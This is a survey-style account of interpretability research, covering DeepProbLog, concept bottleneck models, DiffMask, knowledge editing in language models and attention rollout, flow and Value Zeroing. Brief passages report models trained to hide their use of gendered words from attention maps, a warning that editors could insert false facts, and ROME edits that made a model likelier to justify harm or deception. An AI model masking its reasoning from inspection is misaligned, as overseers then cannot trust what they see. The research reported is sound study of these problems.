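Suppose the reader gives image A a 0.8 probability of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 7, and gives image B a 0.9 probability of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 1. There are then four possible pairs of digits.

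| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Only the first row gives a sum of 3, so P(sum = 3) = 0.72. If several rows gave the same sum, the program would add their probabilities.

The training data contain the sum of each pair but no labels for the individual digits. Write *a*ₖ for the probability that image A shows the digit *k*, and *b*ₖ for the same probability for image B. Then

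P(sum = 3) = *a*₀*b*₃ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₃*b*₀

If the correct sum is 3, training minimises the loss −ln P(sum = 3), which is now 0.33. The derivative of P with respect to *a*₁ is *b*₂, or 0.9, so raising *a*₁ would lower the loss. The derivative with respect to *a*₇ is zero, because no digit added to 7 gives 3. The reader's probabilities must sum to one, so *a*₁ can rise only if another probability falls. With this constraint included, the derivative of the loss is −0.2 for the reader's raw score for 1 and +0.2 for its raw score for 7. A training step moves against the derivative, so it raises the first score and lowers the second. Ordinary backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights, so the label for the sum trains the reader to give a higher probability that image A is a 1.

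A single sum can leave several possibilities open, since 3 can be 0 + 3 or 1 + 2. Other pairs resolve the ambiguity because the same reader has to work for all of them. A sum of 0 requires two zeros, and a sum of 18 requires two nines.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that chose one of the 19 possible sums directly from the two images. DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher. After a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers, although its training data contained only single digits. Its accuracy was somewhat lower on these longer sums, because one misread digit makes the whole sum wrong.

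In another experiment, the program contained a sorting procedure, and a network only had to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. This is strong evidence that explicit rules help a system generalise, as long as a person can write those rules down.

### The cost of considering every possibility

To answer a question, DeepProbLog first collects the relevant rules and facts and turns them into a logical formula. According to *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), the formula is in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by *or*. DeepProbLog then compiles the formula into a diagram that is quicker to evaluate. It evaluates the diagram from the individual facts upward, multiplying probabilities at each *and* and adding them at each *or*.

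The number of alternatives can grow very quickly. Two single digits can add up to 9 in ten ways, two three-digit numbers to 999 in 1,000 ways, and two six-digit numbers to 999,999 in a million ways. The diagram reduces the work by merging parts that the alternatives share, but it can still become very large. In the sorting experiment, DeepProbLog took 11 seconds to reach full accuracy with training lists of two numbers, 32 seconds with four and 245 seconds with six. Manhaeve and colleagues reported longer times for the rival system on the same type of processor, with 61 seconds for two numbers and 390 for three.

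### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model trained to read digits using only their sums can get the sums right without learning the digits. If every training pair consisted of a 1 and a 2, a model that mistook each 1 for a 2 and each 2 for a 1 would still get every sum right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) warns that it can happen whenever the training data don't label the concepts between the input and the answer (here, the digits).

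*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem, describes a remedy by Andolfi and Giunchiglia in which a network recognises a concept by its similarity to a few labelled examples. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, labelling one example of each reduces the number of possible shortcuts as much as full labelling would. That condition is plausible for clearly written digits but harder to guarantee for concepts with vague boundaries.

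Shortcuts also limit what a proof can explain. In the example with swapped digits, the proof "2 + 1 = 3" would be valid but would describe the images incorrectly.

### Concepts as an intermediate step

Concept bottleneck models usually have labels for the intermediate step. The first part might predict *red* and *round*, and the second part would use only those concepts to choose the answer *apple*. A user can see which concepts the model detected and correct a mistaken one, which may also correct the answer.

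In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the second part can't solve complex tasks if it is a simple weighted sum, and that nobody can read how it uses the concepts if it is another neural network. Debot and Giuseppe Marra in Leuven, with colleagues in Italy, Switzerland and Cambridge, replaced this part with a memory of logic rules that the model learns during training. Each rule specifies whether each concept must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. With the concepts *red*, *square* and *table*, a rule for *apple* might require *red*, forbid *square* and ignore *table*. For each image, a neural network selects a rule, and the model checks it against the predicted concepts.

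People can inspect the complete list of rules before anyone uses the model, whereas SEDC explains only single decisions. A computer can also check automatically whether every rule for *apple* requires *blue* to be absent. If so, the model will never answer *apple* when it has detected *blue*, whichever rule the network selects. This guarantee covers only what the model detects, so the model could still answer *apple* for a blue object that it mistakes for red.

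The rule selector is itself a neural network that takes the whole image as input, so it could compute the answer directly and then select a rule that produces it. Debot and colleagues proved that three rules are enough for the model to make any yes-or-no decision this way, whatever its concepts are. One rule ignores every concept and always gives *yes*. Another requires all the concepts to be present, and the third requires all of them to be absent, so at least one of these two always gives *no*. Debot and colleagues try to prevent the selector from bypassing the concepts by training the rules to resemble the typical concepts of the examples they apply to.

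Later results from Leuven suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. On photographs of celebrities, this model's concept accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, yet its final answers were slightly more accurate (84.7% against 84.0%). In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the extra information that reaches the answer through the rule selector, and they acknowledge that it makes the model less interpretable.

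The rules also do not explain how the model detected the concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the rule memory to this step. An opaque neural network still predicts a few basic concepts, but learned rules derive the others from them.

### When "stripes" doesn't mean stripes

A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Many concept bottleneck models predict the answer from a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model outputs 0.81 for *stripes* when a striped animal stands on grass and 0.84 when it stands on sand. A user would read both as "striped", but the part of the model that predicts the answer could use the difference to identify the background. Researchers call this concept leakage. It can make the answers more accurate but the explanation incomplete. Colamonaco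 and colleagues avoid it by rounding each concept to yes or no before the model predicts the answer.

Rounding doesn't guarantee that the learned concept matches its name. A model may detect *stripes* from a background or an unrelated texture that often occurs with them, even if people have labelled every training image correctly. Colamonaco and colleagues argue that these models can be called interpretable only if the name and the learned concept match, which users usually can't check.

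Stefano Colamonaco, Debot and Marra in Leuven and Pietro Barbiero at IBM Research in Zurich built their own model, which gives users pictures to inspect. It cuts an image into parts and compares each part with learned prototypes, which are small example pictures. A table lists each prototype's concepts, and an image part takes on the concepts of the prototype it resembles most. If *red* is listed for two prototypes, it means "looks like the first or the second". A user who finds *red* next to a picture of something green can correct the entry or delete the prototype.

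Colamonaco and colleagues tested such corrections on a coloured version of the digit-addition task, with deliberate errors in the concept labels. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their entries in the table raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On bird photographs, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model for both concepts and final answers. On the celebrity photographs, it was less accurate, at 78.5% against 81.3% for concepts and 83.0% against 84.0% for answers.

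More prototypes make the model more accurate but give people more to check. A neural network still matches image parts to prototypes, so users can check that the picture beside *grey hair* shows grey hair, but not why the network matched a new photograph to it.

### Larger models

Of all these methods, counterfactual search is the easiest to apply to a classifier built on a large language model, since it needs only the model's output. The main obstacle is that the search has to run the model many times. In Martens and Provost's study, finding a first explanation took about three seconds for the linear model and almost three minutes for a nonlinear one, mainly because the nonlinear model took longer to score each altered page. A large transformer is also slow to score each altered text, and it is sensitive to the broken sentences left by deleting words.

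DeepProbLog needs a fixed list of possible outputs and rules that connect them to the answer. This works for well-defined tasks such as arithmetic or following a medical protocol, but nobody can write comparable rules for everything a general language model does. Choosing the concepts for a concept bottleneck model is similarly difficult. Colamonaco and colleagues note that large vision-language models can now supply the concept labels, which removes much of the manual work. Someone still has to check the labels, because a model trained on wrong ones will learn the mistakes.

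The probing work on BERT by Miryam de Lhoneux's language group in Leuven has more in common with the Amsterdam research on recurrent networks than with the logic systems developed at the same university.

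## Learned masks and edited facts in Amsterdam, 2019 to 2022

Counterfactual search is slow with a large transformer, so Ivan Titov, Wilker Aziz and their students in Amsterdam trained a second network to predict which parts of the input the transformer could do without. They later used similar methods to find the units that control whether a verb is singular or plural, and to change individual facts stored in a model's weights.

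### Choosing the words before the answer

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, built classifiers that give a rationale for each prediction, which is a short part of the text that is enough to make the prediction. One network reads the whole text and gives each word a gate *z*, a number that multiplies the word's vector, so 0 removes the word and 1 leaves it intact. A second network predicts the answer from what remains. Tao Lei and others had introduced this design in 2016.

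Training relies on gradients, and a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Lei's group used REINFORCE, an algorithm that tries random selections and favours those that work, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Bastings and colleagues instead used gates that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. For each word, the first network predicts two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and the computer draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1:

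*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)¹ᐟᵇ)¹ᐟᵃ

*t* = −0.1 + 1.2*k*

*z* = min(1, max(0, *t*))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *t* = −0.06, so the gate is 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.58, and a draw of 0.9 gives *t* = 1.08, so the gate is 1. Over many draws, the gate is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. For any given *u*, *t* changes smoothly with *a* and *b*, so ordinary gradients can be used to train the model. The probability of a 0 also has a simple formula, which let the researchers set the share of words to keep in advance.

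They tested this on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. For palate, the model selected 7% of the words, and 89.8% of these were in passages that people had marked as relevant. Training with REINFORCE gave 80.5%, and using the words with the highest attention weights as the rationale gave 65.3%. On sentences from film reviews, graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, the model was 45.8% accurate using about 40% of the text, compared with 47.4% for a network that used all of it.

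Agreement with human markings shows that the rationales are plausible. They are also faithful in one respect, because the second network cannot use a word whose gate is 0. But the first network processes the whole text, so it could compute the answer itself and encode it in which words it selects, as the rule selector in the Leuven concept model could.

### Masks for a trained model

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, adapted the gates to models that already exist. Their method, DiffMask, trains a small classifier for each layer of the model. From the hidden states up to that layer, the classifier votes to keep (1) or drop (0) each input token. One vote to drop is enough, so the gate for token *i* at layer *ℓ* is the product of the votes so far:

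*z*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × *v*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × *v*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, where the last factor is the vote at layer *ℓ*

*x̂*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *z*ᵢ)*b*

The vector *b* replaces every dropped token. DiffMask learns it during training, because a vector of zeros might carry some meaning for the model. The model then processes the masked input, and its new output *ŷ* has to stay close to its original output *y*. Training therefore solves a constrained problem:

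minimise the number of tokens with *z*ᵢ ≠ 0, subject to *D*(*y*, *ŷ*) ≤ *m*

The divergence *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *m* is the largest difference allowed. In practice, training adds the penalty *λ*(*D* − *m*) to the number of tokens kept. The weight *λ* rises while *D* is above *m* and falls once *D* drops below it.

Searching each input for the smallest set of words that preserves the answer can mislead researchers about which words the model used. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias and illustrate it with a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage mentions two teams, two practice grounds and two hotels. An exact search keeps only the answer, *Stanford University*, and deletes even the question. A model given only those words will naturally output them, but it may still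 have used other words when it had the full text.

DiffMask reduces the bias in two ways. Its classifiers use only the hidden states up to a given layer, which may not yet contain the answer, and the same classifiers have to work for the whole dataset. When the researchers instead fitted the masks to one sentence at a time, the method dropped every hidden state in every layer, because the replacement vector had adapted to that sentence and could produce the right output by itself.

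### Counting eights and ones

Nobody knows the true explanation of BERT's answers, so De Cao and colleagues first used a task where they could work out the true explanation. A small network received up to ten digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and had to decide whether there were more 8s than 1s. It was over 99% accurate. Its first layer combined each digit with the query but processed the digits separately, so it could not count. The second layer was a GRU.

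The first layer's hidden states formed separate groups for digits in the query and all other digits. This layer had therefore filtered the digits, and the GRU had to count. A correct explanation in terms of these hidden states gives equal credit to every 8 and every 1 and none to other digits.

Exact search always credited a single digit. Its explanations diverged from the correct ones by an average of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, as did those of integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method. Two other methods averaged 0.24 and 0.18, and DiffMask averaged 0.00. When DiffMask could use only the input vectors, which contain nothing about the query, it correctly kept every digit. These results are strong evidence that DiffMask can recover a true explanation, though in a far simpler network than BERT.

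### Sentiment and question answering

In a 12-layer BERT trained on film reviews, DiffMask dropped 46.3% of the input tokens, and the F-score rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. Dropping 67.6% of the hidden states instead raised it to 38.9%. The masks were similar across five training runs. They removed determiners, pronouns and punctuation, but kept adjectives and nouns.

BERT's end-of-sentence marker was unnecessary as an input, but its hidden states were among the most important, which a method that scores only the input would not show. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this position to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

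For question answering, they used a 24-layer BERT. In the Broncos example, the masks in the early layers kept the question, the verb *practice* and all the names that could be answers. The classifiers dropped *Santa Clara Marriott*, the Broncos' hotel, only at layers 13 to 16. Even in higher layers, where the masks removed over 95% of the tokens, BERT gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. When BERT was wrong, the masks still kept the correct answer in about 60% of cases, perhaps because it was still a candidate answer in BERT's processing.

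De Cao and colleagues describe these layers as the point where the model "realizes" that the hotel is irrelevant. This description goes further than the evidence, because DiffMask's classifiers are probes, and BERT may not use the information they detect. Earlier layers may also contain enough information to rule out the hotel, in a form that a small classifier can't detect.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) applied similar gates to networks that pass messages along the links of a graph, to find out which links mattered.

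### Five units out of 1,300

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, reversed the aim by looking for the smallest set of units that would change the output. They used the same LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues had studied by setting one unit at a time to zero. Testing units individually can't find those that work only in combination, and testing every combination is impractical because there are over 100 billion ways to choose four units out of 1,300. Zero may also be the wrong value for switching a unit's function off.

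The new method learns which units to change and what values to give them:

*ĥ* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *h* + *m* ⊙ *b*

The mask *m* is 1 for the units to change and 0 for the rest, *b* holds the new values, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Training lowers the ratio *p*(preferred word)/*p*(alternative), for example *p*(*greets*)/*p*(*greet*), while limiting the number of units changed. The intervention succeeds when the ratio falls below 1. A further penalty discourages changes to the LSTM's other predictions.

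| Intervention | Units changed (average) | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Verb number, at the subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% |
| Verb number, at every word | 3.3 | 99.3% |
| *He* or *she*, at the subject only | 5.7 | 95.8% |
| *He* or *she*, at every word | 3.3 | 100% |

The pronoun sentences had the form *The economist [verb] because he/she*, with job titles that don't specify gender. For verb number, the researchers repeated the single-word intervention on five newly trained LSTMs, and it reversed 88.7% of predictions using 4.7 units on average. With similar settings, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours instead of half an hour, used more units and was less accurate.

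When De Cao and colleagues intervened at every word, their method found the two number units from the earlier study, unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. In every run it also found units 79 and 498, which the one-at-a-time search had missed. When they intervened at a single word, the method used neither 776 nor 988. They suggest that the units found this way start the process of storing the number, and that other units or the memory cells then hold it.

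These few units are enough to control the prediction, but the LSTM may normally use others too. De Cao and colleagues concluded that the units have no other discernible role, because the LSTM's other predictions changed little. But the test sentences all followed short templates, so the units could still have other functions in ordinary text. Researchers later had a similar aim when they searched for circuits in transformers.

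### Changing one fact

A language model's facts can be wrong or become outdated, and retraining is expensive. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained KnowledgeEditor, a hyper-network (a network that produces weights for another network). It takes a question, the model's current answer and the desired answer, and outputs a change to the model's weights. In their example, the edit changes the model's answer for the capital of Namibia from *Namibia* to *Windhoek*. The model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and its answers to other questions stay the same.

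For each weight matrix *W*, the proposed change is

Δ*W* = *σ*(*η*) · (*A* ⊙ ∇*W* + *B*)

∇*W* is the gradient of the error on the new answer. *A* rescales it, *B* adds a shift, and *σ*(*η*), which lies between 0 and 1, leaves the matrix almost unchanged when it is near 0. KnowledgeEditor builds *A* and *B* each as the product of two vectors, so for a 768 by 768 matrix each needs 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

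Training makes the new answer more probable while keeping the model's output probabilities for other questions within a margin of the originals. Whenever KnowledgeEditor succeeds on more than 90% of validation edits, the margin shrinks by a fifth, until it reaches a chosen minimum.

De Cao and colleagues tested it on BERT for fact-checking and on BART, another transformer, for question answering. Most of the edits reversed BERT's verdict or replaced BART's first choice with an answer it had ranked lower, rather than making real corrections. The table shows the results for question answering.

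| Method | Target answer changed | Other answers kept | Human-written paraphrases changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all layers | 100% | 67.6% | 98.8% |
| Ordinary training, first layer | 98.7% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| Hyper-network, limit on size of weight change | 99.1% | 46.7% | 99.2% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7% | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| KnowledgeEditor, also trained on paraphrases | 94.1% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

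The third row shows why the constraint has to apply to the outputs, since even a small change in the weights can alter many answers. On fact-checking, KnowledgeEditor changed 98.8% of the target answers and kept 98.1% of the others. These are good results for a single edit, but even when 98.7% of unrelated answers are kept, about one in 80 changes.

The edits also gave some information about where the model stores facts. They were concentrated more in the matrices that determine the attention weights than in those that produce the value vectors. De Cao and colleagues found this surprising and left it for others to investigate. They also warned that someone could use such a tool to insert false information into a model.

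### What else an edit changes

Newer editors soon replaced KnowledgeEditor. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced one of them, MEND, and suggested that KnowledgeEditor's compressed updates explained its poor results on a text-generation task. Others, such as ROME and MEMIT, locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and then calculate a change to them.

Many reported success rates for model editing were too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly. On average, the methods corrected 38.5% of the answers, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had given the model the preceding words of the correct answer as it produced each new word. Single edits had only minor side effects, but after 1,000 edits in a row the average success rate was about 10%.

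Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that most methods that edit weights collapse under repeated edits. After 100 edits with ROME, a reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics fell almost to zero. AlphaEdit, a newer editor, largely preserved it. A system that left the weights unchanged and retrieved new facts as text updated knowledge better than every weight editor they tested.

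The damage may be avoidable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, report that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 successive edits, while making 10,000 edits at once still worked. They derived a way to make edits one at a time that produces the same weights as making them all at once, apart from rounding errors. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes an editor that changes only selected entries in a separate memory. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

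General test scores can miss narrower effects. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that researchers usually check only facts they already expect to be related to an edit, so they don't detect unexpected damage elsewhere. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's free-form answers before and after ROME edits that included a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up politics connected with Albania or the Soviet Union, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test of the model's attitudes had shown almost no change.

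## Tracing how transformers mix words, 2020 to 2026

DiffMask requires training extra classifiers to find which words a transformer needs. Attention weights are available without extra work, and researchers often display them as a heat map over the sentence. Researchers in Amsterdam and Tilburg studied how much these weights show about context mixing and developed scores that measure the mixing itself.

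### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with recurrent networks. Many LSTM classifiers had a single attention layer on top, which gave each word's hidden state a weight and added up the weighted states before the final prediction. If *waste* had the largest weight in a negative film review, a reader might take it as the reason for the model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights agreed with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights led to different predictions, as they expected of a faithful explanation.

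Neither property held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. For one negative review, a second set of weights highlighted *was* instead of *waste*, but with the rest of the model unchanged, the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with either set. One likely reason is that an LSTM's hidden state at *was* also contains information from the surrounding words.

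Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first result but not the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had searched automatically for alternative attention weights for each text separately, without retraining the model, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several.

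"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first gave every word the same weight. On news articles, the F-score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model barely needed attention and the dataset could not help settle the dispute. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary anyway. They varied a lot for some of the diabetes records, which made the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found less impressive.

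For the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a complete rival model to make nearly the same predictions as the original, but with attention weights as different as possible. They then used each model's weights in a simple network that processes words without context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F-score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the rival's weights 0.700, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. But on a dataset about anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931).

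Many other researchers joined the debate, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys their work. The survey came from CENTAL, a language technology centre at the University of Louvain (UCLouvain), the French-speaking Belgian university separate from KU Leuven. Bibal and colleagues found that whether attention explains a model's output depends partly on the task. When a model classifies a single text, its attention layer works much like a simple gate. In translation, or when a model compares two sentences, changing the learned attention weights harms performance much more.

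The survey also describes an experiment that shows how misleading attention can be. Danish Pruthi and others trained models on gender-biased data and penalised them for attending to gendered words. The models still used these words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, so people who looked at the maps thought the models were unbiased.

### Rollout and flow

Transformers stack many attention layers, so in the upper layers the hidden state at *cabinets* also contains information from *key* and the other words. A large attention weight on that position therefore does not mean a large weight on the word *cabinets* itself. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input words.

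Researchers at the ILLC in Amsterdam trained a small six-layer transformer on Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The model was 96% accurate. In the examples they examined, the raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer and gave no indication of how the model chose.

Each layer had eight attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and Abnar and Zuidema averaged them into one matrix *W*. Row *i* of *W* holds the weights that token *i* uses to blend the other tokens. The layer then adds this blend to the existing hidden states *V*, through what researchers call a residual connection:

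*V*ₗ₊₁ = *V*ₗ + *WV*ₗ = (*W* + *I*)*V*ₗ

*I* is the identity matrix, which passes each token's own state on unchanged. The rows of *W* + *I* add up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halved them:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

Take two tokens and two layers, with invented attention weights.

| Layer | Attention weights *W* | Adjusted weights *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4]] | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7]] |
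| 2 | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.9, 0.1]] | [[0.75, 0.25], [0.45, 0.55]] |

Attention rollout treats the adjusted weights as proportions. In layer 2, the first token takes 0.75 of its new state from its own position and 0.25 from the second position. Those two states are themselves blends of the input tokens. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path down to the input and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices, *A*₂*A*₁. For the first token, this gives

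share of input token 1 = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525

share of input token 2 = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475

Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and the score is the largest total flow that can reach the input token:

flow to input token 1 = min(0.75, 0.6) + min(0.25, 0.3) = 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85

flow to input token 2 = min(0.75, 0.4) + min(0.25, 0.7) = 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65

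The two flows add up to more than one because the method calculates each separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. In deeper networks, several paths can share a pipe, so their minimums can't just be added. Finding the flow then requires a maximum-flow algorithm, which is slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the input length multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow.

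In this example, the raw weights in layer 2 give each token 0.5, while rollout and flow both score the first token higher. Rollout usually concentrates its scores on a few words, and flow spreads them over more words.

### A good result and a weak one

To test the scores, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each score on 2,000 sentences. They also compared the scores with gradients, and repeated the gradient comparison with a version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews.

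| Test | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, word removal, first layer | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Verb number, word removal, final layer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients, final layer | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients, final layer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both methods were much better than raw attention in the final layer, but raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as either (0.69). This supports the view that raw attention's problems start in higher layers, once the hidden states have mixed. It also means that a researcher who knew which layer of this model to look at would have gained little from the new methods.

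The sentiment result is weak for all three scores, and the differences between them are small compared with the variation from sentence to sentence. The result also comes from only 100 sentences. Agreement may be an unusually favourable task, since the answer depends on one or two words.

Abnar and Zuidema presented the methods as tools for visualisation and debugging, and warned that they rely on many simplifications. They also warned that in models that predict the next word, both scores favour words at the start of a text unless the researcher corrects for it, because those words are available to every later position.

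Flow later gained some theoretical support. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that flows within a layer are Shapley values, the fair shares from game theory that Jumelet and colleagues had used to divide an LSTM's computation. Raw attention weights are not Shapley values, except in trivial cases. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extended flow to models that predict the next word, and argued that the original method may break a rule of fair division, that equal contributors get equal shares. The 2022 proof defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their flows, which makes each token's fair share equal to its flow almost by definition. Both proofs concern how to divide the flow fairly, and neither shows that the flow matches what the transformer computes.

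### What the attention weights leave out

Giving the residual connection exactly half the weight is a convenient assumption. In 2021, Goro Kobayashi and others measured the parts of BERT's attention block and found that the residual connection and the rescaling step after it largely cancel out the mixing between words. If that is right, a word's own state should usually count for much more than half.

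Rollout and flow also don't account for the length of the vectors being mixed. Kobayashi's group had found that BERT tends to give frequent tokens large attention weights but short value vectors, so these tokens contribute less than their weights suggest. Both methods also leave out the feed-forward network, which processes each hidden state after the attention step and contains most of a layer's parameters.

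Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same scores whichever answer a researcher wants to explain. After *The key to the cabinets*, for example, the scores for *is* and *are* would be identical. The scores are also never negative, so if *cabinets* pushes the model towards *are*, its positive score could still look like a reason for *is*.

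Chefer and colleagues' alternative starts from a chosen answer and passes credit backwards through the whole network. In each layer, it multiplies each attention weight's credit by that weight's gradient, keeps only the positive results and averages them over the heads. It then multiplies the layers together, as rollout does. They tested it on an image transformer by hiding the highest-scoring parts of each photograph first, so a good method should make accuracy fall quickly. Average accuracy was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with raw attention. Rollout therefore clearly improved on raw attention here too, even though it cannot distinguish between two objects in the same picture.

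### Value Zeroing

Researchers in Tilburg and Amsterdam then developed Value Zeroing, a score that takes the whole layer into account (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*). It removes one word's contribution from the mix and measures how much the result changes, instead of interpreting the attention weights.

Value Zeroing takes the blend for a word *i*, Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, sets *v*ⱼ to zero in every head for one word *j* and runs the rest of the layer as usual, including the residual connection and the feed-forward network. This gives a new output for word *i*, and the score is its distance from the original output:

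*C*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*x̃*ᵢ, *x̃*ᵢ without *j*)

Tilburg's omission score uses the same distance as Value Zeroing but deletes the word from the sentence. In a transformer, deleting a word would also change the attention weights of the remaining words, so the score would mix two effects. Value Zeroing leaves all the attention weights unchanged.

A small example shows why the result can differ from the weights. Suppose that a word's hidden state is (3, 0) and that two other words, with value vectors (0, 8) and (2, 0), each have an attention weight of 0.5. The blend is (1, 4), and adding it to the old state gives (4, 4). Without the first word, the result is (4, 0), and the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Without the second word, it is (3, 4), and the score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The weights are equal, but only the first word makes much difference. (The example leaves out the feed-forward network and the rescaling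 steps.)

### Three tests on agreement

Mohebbi and colleagues needed sentences in which they could be fairly sure which word the model used to reach its answer. They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, and used half to fine-tune models and half to test them. In *The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne*, for instance, the word *do* was hidden and BERT had to choose between *do* and *does*. Only the cue word *pictures* determines the answer. BERT was 96% accurate before fine-tuning and 99% after.

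The first test measured how much of each method's score went to the cue word. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue word more weight than the other context-mixing methods did. Raw attention did worse than random scores, probably because large attention weights often fall on uninformative tokens such as punctuation and end-of-sentence separators.

This test assumes that the hidden word's position draws on the cue directly. An earlier layer may already have copied the grammatical number of *pictures* into the vector of another word, such as *of*. A score that highlighted *of* would then be correct but do badly on the test.

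In the second test, Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes to tell from the hidden word's state whether the cue was singular or plural. They measured the probes with Voita and Titov's description length and checked whether layers with better probe results also had higher scores for the cue. In the third test, they used rollout to combine the attention-based and Value Zeroing scores across all layers, then compared the combined scores with the effect of removing each word from the input. The table gives the rank correlations before and after fine-tuning.

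| Score | Probe results, before / after | Word removal, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Attention weighted by vector length | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 / −0.99 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

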